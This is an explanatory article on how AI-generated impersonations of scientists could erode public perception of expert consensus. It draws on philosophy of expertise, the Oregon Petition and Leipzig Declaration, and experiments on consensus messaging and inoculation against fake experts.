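# AI impersonation of scientists as an attack on expert consensus

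## Why people rely on expert agreement, and how faked experts exploit it

AI impersonation of scientists is the use of generative AI to make a real researcher or doctor appear to say something they never said. The fake may be a cloned voice, an altered video, or a text in the researcher's name and style. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) collects cases in which faked doctors promote food supplements. Anyone could use the same tools to make a settled scientific question look open.

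Hardly anyone can personally check whether a vaccine is safe or whether human activity is warming the climate. Most people rely on what experts seem to think, and above all on expert consensus, the position held by the great majority of qualified specialists in a field. A faked video of a respected specialist denying that position gives viewers false evidence of what experts think, and many viewers have no other evidence to weigh against it.

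### Why deferring to experts is reasonable

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a classic defence of deferring to experts. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, though he does not have the evidence for it. A layperson in that position has not done the research, may never be able to do it, cannot judge the merits of the studies, and might not understand them. Hardwig argues that the belief is still rational, because if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has good reasons to believe it too. Otherwise, the more a society came to know, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which is an odd result. Hardwig also argues that a person who tried to think for themselves on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

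Hardwig's 1985 argument assumes that the layperson is right about what the expert believes, which there was little reason to spell out at the time. Impersonation attacks that assumption. A viewer of a forged video may have sound reasons to trust the climatologist in it, since she has the training and did the research, but she never made the statement. Hardwig thought a layperson could spot a few of the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but questions about training and competence don't expose a fake of a competent expert.

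Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two apparent experts contradict each other: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' appraisals of the two rivals (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest on technical premises the novice cannot check. Credentials, interests and track record all belong to the person, so a forger who impersonates a real scientist gets all three at once. A sceptical viewer who looks up the name will find a real professor with real publications, so a check that might expose an invented doctor makes an impersonation more convincing.

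### What agreement adds

Goldman also asks how much weight numbers deserve, and he answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. A listener starts with some odds that a claim H is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. For a single expert X, this is the probability that X would assert H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would assert it if it were false. When another expert, Y, agrees, the ratio becomes

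[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] ÷ [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H)]

where P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y asserts H, given that X does and that H is true.

Suppose, for illustration, that each expert asserts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One expert's assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes a listener from an even chance to 80%. A fully independent colleague who agrees raises the ratio to 16 (94%), and a third raises it to 64 (98%). But if Y repeats whatever X says, P(Y | X, H) and P(Y | X, not-H) both equal 1, so the ratio stays at 4 and the listener learns nothing new from Y. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that if one could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts as one opinion. Working scientists fall somewhere in between.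 They share influences but also have reason to criticise one another's results, so Goldman thinks novices may presume some independence.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and says that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. That dispute concerns people who really hold the opinion, so it doesn't affect the case of faked experts. Someone who publishes ten faked scientists would publish them whether the claim was true or false, so the true likelihood ratio is 1, meaning they provide no evidence either way. An audience unaware of this hears ten independent voices. Malkoç calls this fabricated corroboration the "synthetic chorus effect", and includes videos, cloned websites and invented patients in it.

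On the figures above, each denial from another independent expert divides the odds by four. A person who has heard three climatologists affirm the consensus would drop from 98% to 94% confidence in it after one convincing fake, and to 50% after three. Someone who knows that thousands of climatologists agree should barely change their mind. If people reason roughly this way, which is uncertain, a fake is most dangerous to those with only a vague idea of how far the experts agree.

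### Perceived consensus and the gateway belief model

Researchers call this idea perceived consensus, meaning the share of experts that a member of the public thinks agree. They usually measure it by asking for an estimate between 0% and 100%. For example, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, give participants a slider and ask "what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". Someone who answers 60% has a perceived consensus of 60%, although the true figure is about 97% or higher.

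The gateway belief model is a theory of what follows from the estimate. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, set it out for climate change, in three steps:

1. A message about the experts changes a person's perceived consensus.
2. The new estimate changes what the person thinks and feels about the subject: whether climate change is happening, whether people cause it, and how worrying it is.
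3. Those beliefs and worries change the person's support for public action.

The model starts from a mental shortcut, which *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* quotes as "consensus implies correctness". People's estimate of expert agreement shapes their beliefs, which then shape their support for action. Van der Linden's group had true messages in mind. Logemann and colleagues apply the model to false messages, which lower the estimate and, through it, belief and support. Critics doubt that much of this loss is passed on when people interpret such messages in light of views they already hold. Even if the model is right, the effect should shrink at each step. If a fake cut perceived consensus by 10 points and each later step passed on a fifth of the change, beliefs would move by 2 points and support for action by 0.4, which few experiments could detect. The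 estimate of agreement is therefore the first place to look for damage.

### Five kinds of message

People can be misled this way without distrusting science. Allchin (2021) argues in *Who Speaks for Science?* that people who reject a consensus often do trust science, but have mistaken an imitation for the real thing. These imitations take many forms, and the same false claim, such as "Human emissions are not warming the climate", can appear in all of them.

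As an anonymous falsehood, the sentence appears in a post from an unnamed account, with no author and no title.

A fake expert is a real person presented as an authority on a subject in which they have no relevant expertise. For example, a website might introduce a metallurgist with a doctorate as "a scientist" when he says that human emissions are not warming the climate. The Oregon Petition does this on a large scale, citing more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) uses the petition's text as test material. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) defines an expert in the fullest sense as someone who has superior knowledge, uses it to help laypeople, and has the public standing that makes laypeople listen. A pseudoexpert seeks that standing but is unable or unwilling to help them.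 The metallurgist need not be a pseudoexpert, because the fault may lie with the website that introduced him.

An image generator and a chatbot can be used to invent an expert, such as a "climatologist" with a made-up name, portrait and university post. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from impersonating a real clinician, because an impersonator appropriates existing authority while an inventor has to construct it. The paper uses "synthetic authority" for the apparent credibility that either method produces.

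A written misattributed endorsement could be an open letter that says human emissions are not warming the climate and bears the name of a real, well-known climatologist who never saw it. If the letter also imitates her writing style, it is an impersonation. The climatologist is a full expert in Fuhrer's sense, with knowledge, a public role and standing, and the forger takes only her standing. The category includes more than false signatures, and the American Medical Association, a US professional body for doctors, refers in its policy framework on deepfakes to content that falsely conveys a physician's "endorsement, authorship or medical judgment".

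A deepfake is video or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. In a deepfake, the same climatologist appears to say the same sentence to the camera, with her own face and voice. Malkoç calls this effect "embodied authority transfer" when the person impersonated is a clinician.

### What "works better" could mean

Whether impersonation works better than an anonymous lie is three questions, which a researcher would want to answer separately.

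A credential should raise source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and source credibility depends only on the reputation. To isolate the credential's effect, a researcher would compare a post with no named author to the same post attributed to a climatologist nobody has heard of. If a metallurgist with a doctorate persuades as well as the climatologist does, then audiences respond to the doctorate and ignore the field.

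Another question is how much a specific, known person adds beyond the credential. A familiar scientist may be more persuasive because people know their track record and perhaps like them. A surprising defection might also carry extra weight, since by Barnett's reasoning people learn more from an opinion they could not have predicted. But surprise can also arouse suspicion, and a viewer who knows the climatologist's views may conclude that the letter is a forgery. Many people cannot name a single climatologist, so the famous professor and the invented one are equally unknown to them. Any experiment therefore has to ask participants whom they recognise.

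Realistic video may make a statement more persuasive than the same words from the same person in print. It may hold attention better, and unlike an open letter, it seems to prove that the person really said the words. That apparent proof matters more when the speaker is a specific person, so video may add more for a known scientist than for an anonymous face. A researcher who tests video with only one kind of speaker would miss this difference.

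Malkoç predicts that belief will rise from text to an anonymous AI avatar to a deepfake of a recognised clinician, with the largest jump at the deepfake. But the deepfake adds both a medical title and a known identity, so either could cause the jump. Without a written message in the clinician's name, the comparison also couldn't show whether the forger needed a video at all.

### An experiment that would separate them

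A cleaner test would keep the sentence about emissions identical and randomly assign each person to one combination of speaker and format.

| Speaker | In writing | On video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Anonymous falsehood | Avatar with no name or title |
| Real scientist from an unrelated field | Fake expert | Fake expert, filmed |
| Unknown "climatologist" | Invented expert | Invented expert, AI-generated |
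| Well-known climatologist | Written misattributed endorsement | Deepfake |

Comparisons down a column give the effects of credential and person, and comparisons across a row give the effect of video. Testing whether video helps a known scientist more than it helps a stranger means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single difference of the same size. This test probably needs the largest sample in the design.

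The experiment also needs a group that sees no false message, to show whether each message raised or lowered acceptance of the claim. Suppose 30% of people accept the claim after the anonymous post and 34% after the deepfake. If 20% of people who saw neither accept it, both messages persuaded people and the deepfake persuaded more. If 34% of people who saw neither accept it, the deepfake had no effect and the post made people less likely to accept the claim.

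Published experiments cover parts of the table. One experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* introduced a deepfaked witness either as a "respected local GP" or in terms meant to undermine her, and included a group that saw no deepfake. It varied the speaker's credibility and kept the format fixed. A 2021 experiment by Murphy and Flynn, one of the 22 papers in the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, did roughly the reverse, presenting misinformation as text, as text with a photograph, or as a deepfake. It measured false memory rather than belief in a scientific claim.

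The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of groups. Baydili and colleagues insist on separating perceived credibility, changed behaviour and clinical harm, because evidence for one does not establish the next. For faked scientists, four measures seem necessary: belief in the claim itself, perceived consensus, trust in scientists, and behaviour, such as signing a petition or skipping a vaccination. These can differ within one viewer, who may reject a faked climatologist's claim about emissions but still conclude that the experts are divided, or believe the claim and not act on it.

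Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people of a coming deception and refuting a weakened example of it, by analogy with a vaccine. Debunking means correcting a falsehood after people have met it. To test inoculation, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker used four groups: one received the warning, one the misinformation, one both, and one neither. Researchers can easily leave out the warning-only group, but without it they can't tell whether the warning itself does harm by making people suspicious of true statements.

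### Deceiving people and devaluing experts

That suspicion is a separate harm from false belief. Deception gets people to accept a forged statement and works only while they trust the scientist, whereas devaluing experts makes people stop believing genuine ones. Think Global Health, a health policy website, describes both: patients who watch synthetic doctors may follow bad advice, and may also start to doubt authentic medical guidance. A fake that fools nobody can still devalue experts because it reminds viewers that the next video might be false too. A dishonest speaker can exploit the same doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake (the liar's dividend). In the extreme case, Hardwig wrote, a layperson cannot find out who the experts are, and rational deference becomes impossible.

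The two harms move some measurements in opposite directions. A viewer who is deceived may trust the climatologist as much as before, or more, while a viewer who detects the forgery may trust her less, although she had no part in it. An average over both could show no change in trust. One remedy is to end by showing every group a genuine statement by the same scientist and asking whether they think it is real and whether they believe it.

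## The Oregon Petition and its effect on perceived scientific agreement

Campaigners were collecting names to make a scientific consensus look weaker long before anyone could clone a scientist's voice. The best-known attempt is probably the Oregon Petition, officially the Global Warming Petition Project. Psychologists later showed its text to well over a thousand people and measured how far their estimates of scientific agreement fell. Few other real campaigns in this subject have had their effects measured.

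### Gathering the names

In 1998 tens of thousands of American scientists received a letter, an article and a petition form in the post (Lahsen 2005, *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*). Signers urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions would cause catastrophic warming. The organiser, the chemist Arthur Robinson, ran the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, which according to Lahsen consisted of Robinson and his 21-year-old son in one room on a farm.

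Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, signed the mailing's covering letter. Robinson, his son and two astrophysicists wrote an accompanying "scientific summary" and formatted it like an article from the Academy's own journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Many people called the Academy to ask whether it had turned against the theory of global warming. On 20 April, its council replied in the *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) that the petition had nothing to do with the Academy and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript. Seitz signed the letter himself, so nobody had impersonated him. The manuscript comes closer to impersonation, though of a journal rather than a person.

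By then the petition had about 15,000 signatures and was already being used politically. The Global Climate Coalition's *Climate Watch* (1998), an industry newsletter, ran the headline "More than 15,000 scientists urge U.S. to reject Kyoto". Senator Chuck Hagel told a congressional hearing that nearly all of the 15,000 had the technical training to evaluate climate data. Lahsen went through the list and found very few people with credentials in climate science and many who claimed no advanced degree.

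There are conflicting accounts of who funded the petition. Lahsen writes that Robinson at first declined to name his backers and then, under pressure, acknowledged that they were mainly industry groups. In their *Explanation* (2007), the organisers said that private donations had paid for everything and that no money had come from the coal, oil or gas industries.

### Who could sign, and who checked

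The organisers circulated the petition again in 2007, and the list grew to 31,487 names. Signers needed a Bachelor of Science degree or higher in a field the organisers considered appropriate. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* lists these fields, which include computer science, food science, forestry, medicine and metallurgy.

Greenberg (2017), in *No, 30,000 scientists have not said climate change is a hoax*, took the breakdown of signers from the petition's website. Of the signers, 12,715 had only a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and 9,029 had a PhD. About 12% had trained in a subject directly related to the Earth's physical environment. Skeptical Science counted 39 climatologists, or roughly one signer in 800. Most of the others are fake experts in the sense used here, though many may have signed in good faith without ever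 claiming to be climate experts.

A few of the names were false. In *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998), The Seattle Times reported that environmental groups had found "Perry S. Mason", "Michael J. Fox" and "Dr. Geri Halliwell" on the list. Halliwell was a member of the Spice Girls, and the form returned under her name listed a degree in microbiology and a home in Boston. Robinson said he had been duped, and admitted that he had made little attempt to verify credentials and could not filter out fakes among thousands of signatures. Lahsen explains that critics planted bogus names, including *Star Wars* characters, to demonstrate this lack of screening. The organisers deleted Halliwell's name but kept Perry Mason's, saying he was a real chemist with a PhD.

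Opponents of the petition invented the expert "Dr. Halliwell" of Boston and gave her a pop singer's name. The prank showed that a false name could get onto the petition, but it provides little evidence of how many other names were false.

Asking the signers is a better test. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields. Of the 26 it could identify, 11 still agreed with the petition, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. Greenberg reports that six others would not sign again, three did not remember the petition, one had died and five did not reply. Those three may have forgotten, or someone may have signed for them. The sample is too small to estimate the percentage of all signers who still agreed, but it suggests that even among the best-qualified signers, support was weaker than the total number of signatures implied.

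### What 31,000 names amount to

Critics usually compare the number of signers with the much larger number of people who have degrees or jobs in the same fields. Skeptical Science counted more than 10.6 million US science graduates in the petition's chosen fields since 1970–71, of whom the signers make up about 0.3%. Gigafact (2025) puts the share at 0.25%. Scholars and Rogues (2015), a blog, compared the signers with the 7.2 million people employed in those fields in 2013 and got less than 0.5%.

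These figures show that 31,000 is a small part of American science, but they do not measure opinion. Most of the 10.6 million graduates probably never received a form, so the lack of their signatures does not mean they rejected the petition. Fifteen thousand signatures would be a strong response if the organisers sent out 100,000 forms, but a weak one if they sent a million.

The more basic problem is that the petition could have collected about 31,000 signatures whether or not a consensus existed. If 97% of the 10.6 million graduates accepted human-caused warming, the remaining 3% would still be 318,000 people, about ten times the number who signed. If 40% had doubts, there would be over four million potential signers, and a mailing of the same size might well have produced a longer list. But a reader who sees only "31,000 scientists" cannot tell which situation produced that number, so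 the likelihood ratio in Goldman's formula is close to 1.

A survey avoids this because it also counts people who disagree with the petition. In a 2009 survey of earth scientists, cited by Skeptical Science, 97.5% of the climatologists actively publishing on climate change said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures.

### The Leipzig Declaration

The false names on the Oregon Petition mostly belonged to people who were clearly not climatologists. An earlier list had a more serious problem because it included some working scientists who said they had never signed the statement.

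The physicist Fred Singer, head of the Science and Environmental Policy Project, wrote the Leipzig Declaration after a November 1995 conference in Leipzig and revised it in 1997. The declaration denied that there was a general scientific consensus on greenhouse warming. A supportive article in Capitalism Magazine, *Scientists Warn That Actions Based On Unverified Climate Models Is Premature* (1998), claimed that more than 140 climate scientists had endorsed it.

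Two journalists then investigated the signers, according to SourceWatch's *Leipzig Declaration on Global Climate Change*, an entry in a wiki run by a campaign group. David Olinger of the *St. Petersburg Times* reported in 1996 that 25 signers were television weather presenters and that some signers had no college degree. A reporter from the Danish national broadcaster tried to contact all 33 European signers but could not locate four. Twelve denied having signed, and some had not heard of the declaration. Those who confirmed their signatures included a medical doctor, a nuclear scientist and an expert on flying insects. Singer later removed some of the names. Congressional Digest's *Leipzig Declaration* (2005) credits the text with 105 signers and still describes all of them as climate scientists.

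If the 12 were telling the truth, the declaration misattributed endorsements to 12 of the 29 European signers the reporter could reach. A few may have signed and forgotten, or not wanted to admit it to a journalist. Carelessness could also explain some cases, for example if an organiser copied names from a list of conference guests. Whether false listings were careless or deliberate, they misled readers about those scientists' views. The problem was discovered only when a journalist phoned the signers, some time after the declaration began circulating.

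### What the petition did to people's estimates

Sander van der Linden and three colleagues tested the Oregon Petition's effect on the public in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science. Respondents rated the claim that scientists have reached no consensus as the most familiar and the most persuasive, so the team chose the petition, a real-world version of that claim, as its test material.

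For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,167 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person estimated the percentage of scientists who agree on human-caused climate change, saw the material for one of six groups, and then estimated the percentage again. To disguise the purpose, the researchers told participants they would be asked about a topic chosen at random from 20 media topics, but everyone got climate change.

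The consensus message was a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The brief inoculation warned that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest disagreement among scientists, and repeated that climate scientists hardly disagree. The detailed inoculation added that some of the petition's signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science.

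| What participants saw | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | 72.18% | 72.53% | +0.35 |
| Consensus message | 70.58% | 90.30% | +19.72 |
| Petition | 72.04% | 63.05% | −8.99 |
| Consensus message, then petition | 73.48% | 72.99% | −0.51 |
| Consensus message, brief inoculation, then petition | 73.29% | 79.76% | +6.47 |
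| Consensus message, brief and detailed inoculation, then petition | 71.23% | 83.94% | +12.71 |

The petition alone lowered people's estimate of scientific agreement by about nine points, when that estimate was already some 25 points too low. People who saw only the petition rated it an average of 3.71 on a seven-point scale of how convincing it was, while those who saw only the pie chart rated the chart 5.11. A message can apparently shift people's sense of what experts think even when they find it rather weak.

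In the fourth row, people who saw both messages ended where they began. If the two effects simply added up, their estimates should have risen by about 11 points (19.72 minus 8.99). The petition therefore lowered estimates by about 20 points after the consensus message, compared with nine without it. One possible reason is that an estimate near 90% has more room to fall. Another is that people who meet two flatly contradictory claims give up on both and go back to their first guess. Cook, in *Inoculation theory*, favours something like the second explanation, and compares fact and falsehood to matter and antimatter. He saw perceived consensus drop in his own experiment with the same petition text, and he worries less that people will believe the falsehood than that they will stop believing the truth.

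The petition alone lowered perceived scientific agreement by a similar amount among Democrats, independents and Republicans, between 8.5 and 9.1 points. When people saw the consensus message first, Democrats and independents ended roughly where they had started, but Republicans ended eight points lower. The eight-point figure is rough because only 390 Republicans took part across all six groups, or around 65 in each.

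Compared with people who saw the consensus message and the petition with no warning, those who received the brief inoculation gave estimates about 7 points higher, and those who received the detailed one about 13 points higher. The experiment cannot separate the protective effect of a warning from that of repetition, because no group was warned about misleading tactics without also being reminded of the consensus. Every inoculated group had seen the pie chart, and the brief inoculation restated the consensus as part of its refutation, so inoculated participants encountered the true figure, or something close to it, at least twice.

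### Whether the protection replicates and lasts

Williams and Bond repeated the study with 792 people, again from Mechanical Turk, and published it under the original title, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, with "a replication study" added. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The consensus message again raised perceived consensus, and so did an inoculation given before the misinformation. But the inoculation did not counteract the misinformation any better than the consensus message alone did.

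That is roughly what one would expect if much of the original benefit came from repeating the consensus. But inoculation may also have a modest extra effect that the sample was too small to detect, since Williams and Bond had a little over a third as many participants. Their result weakens the case for adding a warning but doesn't settle it.

Maertens and colleagues got more favourable results in another preregistered replication, published in 2020. They combined a consensus message with an inoculation and waited a week before showing people the misinformation. They replicated the original effects, including the protection from inoculation. The effect of the consensus message partly faded over the week, while the inoculation effect held steady. The delay made the test more realistic, because few people read a warning moments before they see the falsehood it describes, but a week is still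 short given that the petition has been circulating since 1998.

Two preregistered replications both found that the consensus message works and that misinformation weakens its effect, but their results differ on whether a warning adds anything. Neither team found that a warning did harm, so a campaign could reasonably include one, but it should rely mainly on stating the consensus clearly.

### Does perceived consensus change what people believe?

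A nine-point change in perceived consensus matters mainly if it changes other beliefs or attitudes. The gateway belief model predicts that it will, but the 2017 experiment found very little sign of this. The petition changed people's estimates of scientific agreement but had little other measurable effect. The messages had no notable effect on whether people thought climate change was happening or caused by humans, or on how much they worried about it. The one exception was support for public action, which the consensus message raised by 0.14 of a point compared with the control group.

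Critics had reason to expect this. In 2011, Dan Kahan and two colleagues set out the "cultural cognition" thesis, that people judge evidence about contested subjects by whether it fits their group's values. Lahsen similarly observed that people in climate politics tend to accept the scientific opinions that suit them. On this view, a person hostile to climate policy will dismiss a claim about 97% of scientists or explain it away, and messages about consensus will only widen the gap between the two sides. Critics have also complained that the experiments are unrealistic, since people outside a laboratory rarely hear a consensus message without also hearing it contradicted.

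There is a statistical objection too, which applies to any model of this kind. The total effect of a message on belief is

total effect = (a × b) + c

where a is the change the message causes in perceived consensus, b is the change in belief that goes with each point of perceived consensus, and c is whatever the message does by other routes. Random assignment gives a trustworthy estimate of a and of the total. It does not do this for b, because nobody can randomly assign people a perceived consensus; researchers can only observe that people whose estimates fell more also tended to lose more belief. The influence could run the other way, if someone who comes to doubt climate change then concludes that the experts must be divided. Or a general distrust of scientists might lower both at once.

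Van der Linden's team has answers to some of these criticisms. Republicans raised their estimates by 23 points after the consensus message, more than Democrats did, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that such messages polarise. The team adds that true polarisation in response to mixed evidence is fairly rare, and that selective exposure to partisan media probably explains more of the political divide. They concede that their Republican participants gave the petition more weight when they saw both messages, and that other researchers have found signs of a backlash among strong supporters of free markets. The weak effects on belief are consistent with the model, which predicted only small changes. The increase in support for action was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for perceived consensus, as expected if the whole effect passed through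 that estimate.

The missing effects on belief are only weak evidence against the model, because an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect them. If each 10-point loss of perceived consensus lowers belief by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, a nine-point loss lowers it by 0.18. With about 360 people in each group and answers that typically vary by 1.3 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1, so an experiment that compared only the final answers would miss the effect about half the time. But this defense relies on b, the model's estimate of how much perceived consensus affects belief, which random assignment does not establish.

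Logemann and colleagues have since looked for downstream effects of misinformation by reanalysing two earlier experiments in which Americans saw a petition that cast doubt on the consensus. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*. In the first experiment, 207 people saw a consensus message, either alone or followed by misinformation. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus and, to a lesser extent, belief that climate change is happening, but it did not significantly change every belief, and some links in the model were weak. In the second, 755 people either saw the misinformation or did a neutral task. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus, belief in human causation, worry, and willingness to support action.

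The second experiment is the best evidence so far that this kind of message reduces more than readers' estimates of scientific agreement. Participants were randomly assigned to see the misinformation, so reading it caused the drop in belief. It is less certain how much of that drop came through perceived consensus. The analysis also found an effect on support for action that did not go through the estimate of agreement. The Oregon Petition's text may help explain this, because besides counting scientists, it makes claims about the science, such as that carbon dioxide benefits plants. A reader could lose confidence because of that argument and lower their estimate of agreement afterwards.

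Van der Linden, who co-authored both the original model and the reanalysis, told Dolan that it is harder to predict which beliefs will change in response to misinformation than in response to accurate consensus messages. He also noted that the samples did not represent the population, as they leaned liberal and well educated, and he was surprised that people so accepting of climate science changed their views at all. Confirmation by researchers with no stake in the model would be very useful.

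### Thousands of strangers and one famous scientist

Van der Linden's team removed everything that identified the petition's source, to separate the effect of the message from the source's reputation. Participants read that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed, but they saw no list of names and no mention of Seitz or Robinson. The nine-point drop therefore came from a large number and a vague credential, which shows that a campaign can lower perceived consensus without any scientist the audience knows or admires.

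The experiment doesn't show whether one famous scientist would have more or less effect than the 31,000 signatures, because no group saw a well-known climatologist reject the consensus. It also had no group that read the same claims from an anonymous source without signatures, so the effect of the signatures themselves is unknown. The closest the petition campaign came to using a famous name was Seitz's letter. Calls to the Academy suggest that the package impressed some recipients, but there was no comparison group, and the imitation journal article may have misled the callers.

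The detailed inoculation would also be of little use against a deepfake of a real climatologist. It told people that many of the signers had no relevant expertise and that some did not exist, and neither objection would apply to her. A refutation would have to show that she never made the statement, which readers can't determine from the number of science graduates in the United States.

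## Teaching people to recognise fake experts: the inoculation experiments

Van der Linden's team warned people about one petition. That warning is unlikely to help against the next campaign, which will have a different name and different signatures. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, calls this kind of warning issue-based inoculation. Technique-based inoculation teaches people a trick that many campaigns share, such as the use of fake experts. Psychologists hope that people who understand the trick will recognise it in claims they haven't been warned about.

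A general lesson in recognising fake experts would be useful against forgeries, because nobody can write a specific warning about a video that does not exist yet. But the best-known lesson of this kind teaches people to look for missing credentials, and a forged video of a real climatologist shows someone whose credentials are genuine. Whether the lesson could still help depends partly on how well it works against ordinary fake experts, and the evidence on that is mixed.

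### The cigarette advertisement

In the second experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker recruited 392 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender and income. Half read a 358-word lesson on fake experts, illustrated with an old advertisement in which "20,679 Physicians" vouched for a brand of cigarette. The lesson compared the tobacco industry's approach with similar efforts on climate change, but did not mention the Oregon Petition. The researchers used a tobacco example to teach people the general technique. They picked this advertisement because, like the petition, it cited a large number of people.

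Half of each group then read 406 words copied from the petition's website, with a picture of the signed petition. Afterwards everyone estimated the level of scientific agreement on human-caused warming by choosing a range, such as 50–70%, and the researchers used its midpoint.

| What participants read | People | Average perceived consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text (control group) | 98 | 54.5% |
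| Petition text | 99 | 44.5% |
| Lesson | 98 | 50.4% |
| Lesson, then petition text | 97 | 51.6% |

The petition text lowered the average estimate by 10 points, and the lesson seems to have prevented most of that drop, but the statistical evidence is less clear. The team tested the petition's effect by comparing everyone who read it with everyone who did not. Inoculated readers' estimates did not fall, so the average effect across both halves was only about 4 points, with a p-value of 0.092. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the text had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The lesson's protective effect, measured as how much it reduced the drop, also missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.069. A direct comparison of the control group with people who read only the petition text looks stronger, because on the published figures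 that 10-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error.

The paper's conclusion rests on how the effects varied with participants' self-rated support for unregulated markets, which tends to go with doubt about climate science. Among people who read only the petition text, strong free-market supporters became less accepting of climate science and those with little sympathy for free markets became more accepting, so the average hid both changes. The petition text did not have this polarising effect on people who had read the lesson first. This pattern was significant for perceived consensus (p = 0.023) and for acceptance of human-caused warming (p = 0.010). It was not significant for the other three outcomes: the share of climate change people attributed to humans, trust in climate scientists, and support for climate policy.

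The researchers suggest that free-market supporters resist being misled because they think it violates their right to accurate information. That is possible, but they did not test it. They were also looking for a three-way interaction, in which the lesson changes how the petition's effect depends on people's views about markets. Fewer than 100 people per group is very few for this, since a handful of unusual free-market supporters in one group could shift the result.

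A smaller problem is that the number of attention checks differed between groups, from none for the control group, which read no text, to two for others. The researchers kept only people who passed their checks, so the control group probably included some inattentive people who would have been excluded from the other groups.

### A staged debate

The same paper's first experiment, with 714 Americans, concerned false balance, which is news coverage that gives a small minority of dissenters the same weight as the mainstream. Participants read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before reading it, some participants read a text reporting 97% agreement among scientists, some read a lesson on how the tobacco industry staged a fake debate about smoking, and some read both.

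The article alone lowered perceived consensus from 68.9% in the control group to 63.5%. People who had read the lesson estimated 70.0%, about the same as the control group. The consensus message had a much larger effect, with an average estimate of 86.1%, and adding the lesson brought no further gain (83.9%). The lesson reduced trust in contrarian scientists but not in climate scientists.

This article resembles a faked climatologist more than the petition does, because a reader could not dismiss the contrarians for lacking a scientific background. The consensus message still had an effect alongside the article, whereas in van der Linden's experiment the petition cancelled it. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker think this may be because the petition denies the consensus outright, while a balanced article only implies that there isn't one. If they are right, a faked scientist who disputes the temperature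 record should do less damage to a well-informed viewer than one who says that most colleagues privately disagree with the consensus.

### The German replication

In *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021) repeated the fake-expert experiment with 629 people in Germany, using translated texts. They connected the Oregon Petition to the Leipzig Declaration to make it more relevant to German readers. Perceived consensus was 77.5% in the control group, 75.0% after the petition text, 78.9% after the lesson and 79.3% after both. The drop of about 2.5 points after the petition text was not significant, and was smaller than the 10-point drop in the United States.

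The lesson raised estimates by about 3 points whether or not people went on to read the petition, so it seems to have worked as a mild reminder that a consensus exists rather than as protection. Schmid-Petri and Bürger also did not find the American pattern, in which the lesson removed a split between people with different views on free markets. They did confirm that in Germany, too, people who favour free markets, hold populist attitudes or lean to the right are more sceptical about climate change.

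They offer several explanations. Participants already accepted climate science, averaging 4.28 out of 5 in the control group. About 63% had a university degree, compared with roughly 18% of Germans. Few strongly supported free markets (the average was 1.96 out of 5), so if the lesson mainly protects such people, the study had little chance of detecting the effect.

The last point seems right, but the others explain less than they appear to. A group that starts at 77% has little need of a lesson, but its estimate can still fall a long way. Van der Linden's participants started at 72%, and the petition still lowered their estimate by nine points. The Americans in the experiments that Logemann and colleagues reanalysed were also well educated and mostly liberal, and misinformation lowered their estimates too.

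The German material may also have been weaker. Schmid-Petri and Bürger shortened the texts after a pretest, and the petition in their version had fewer signatories than the original.

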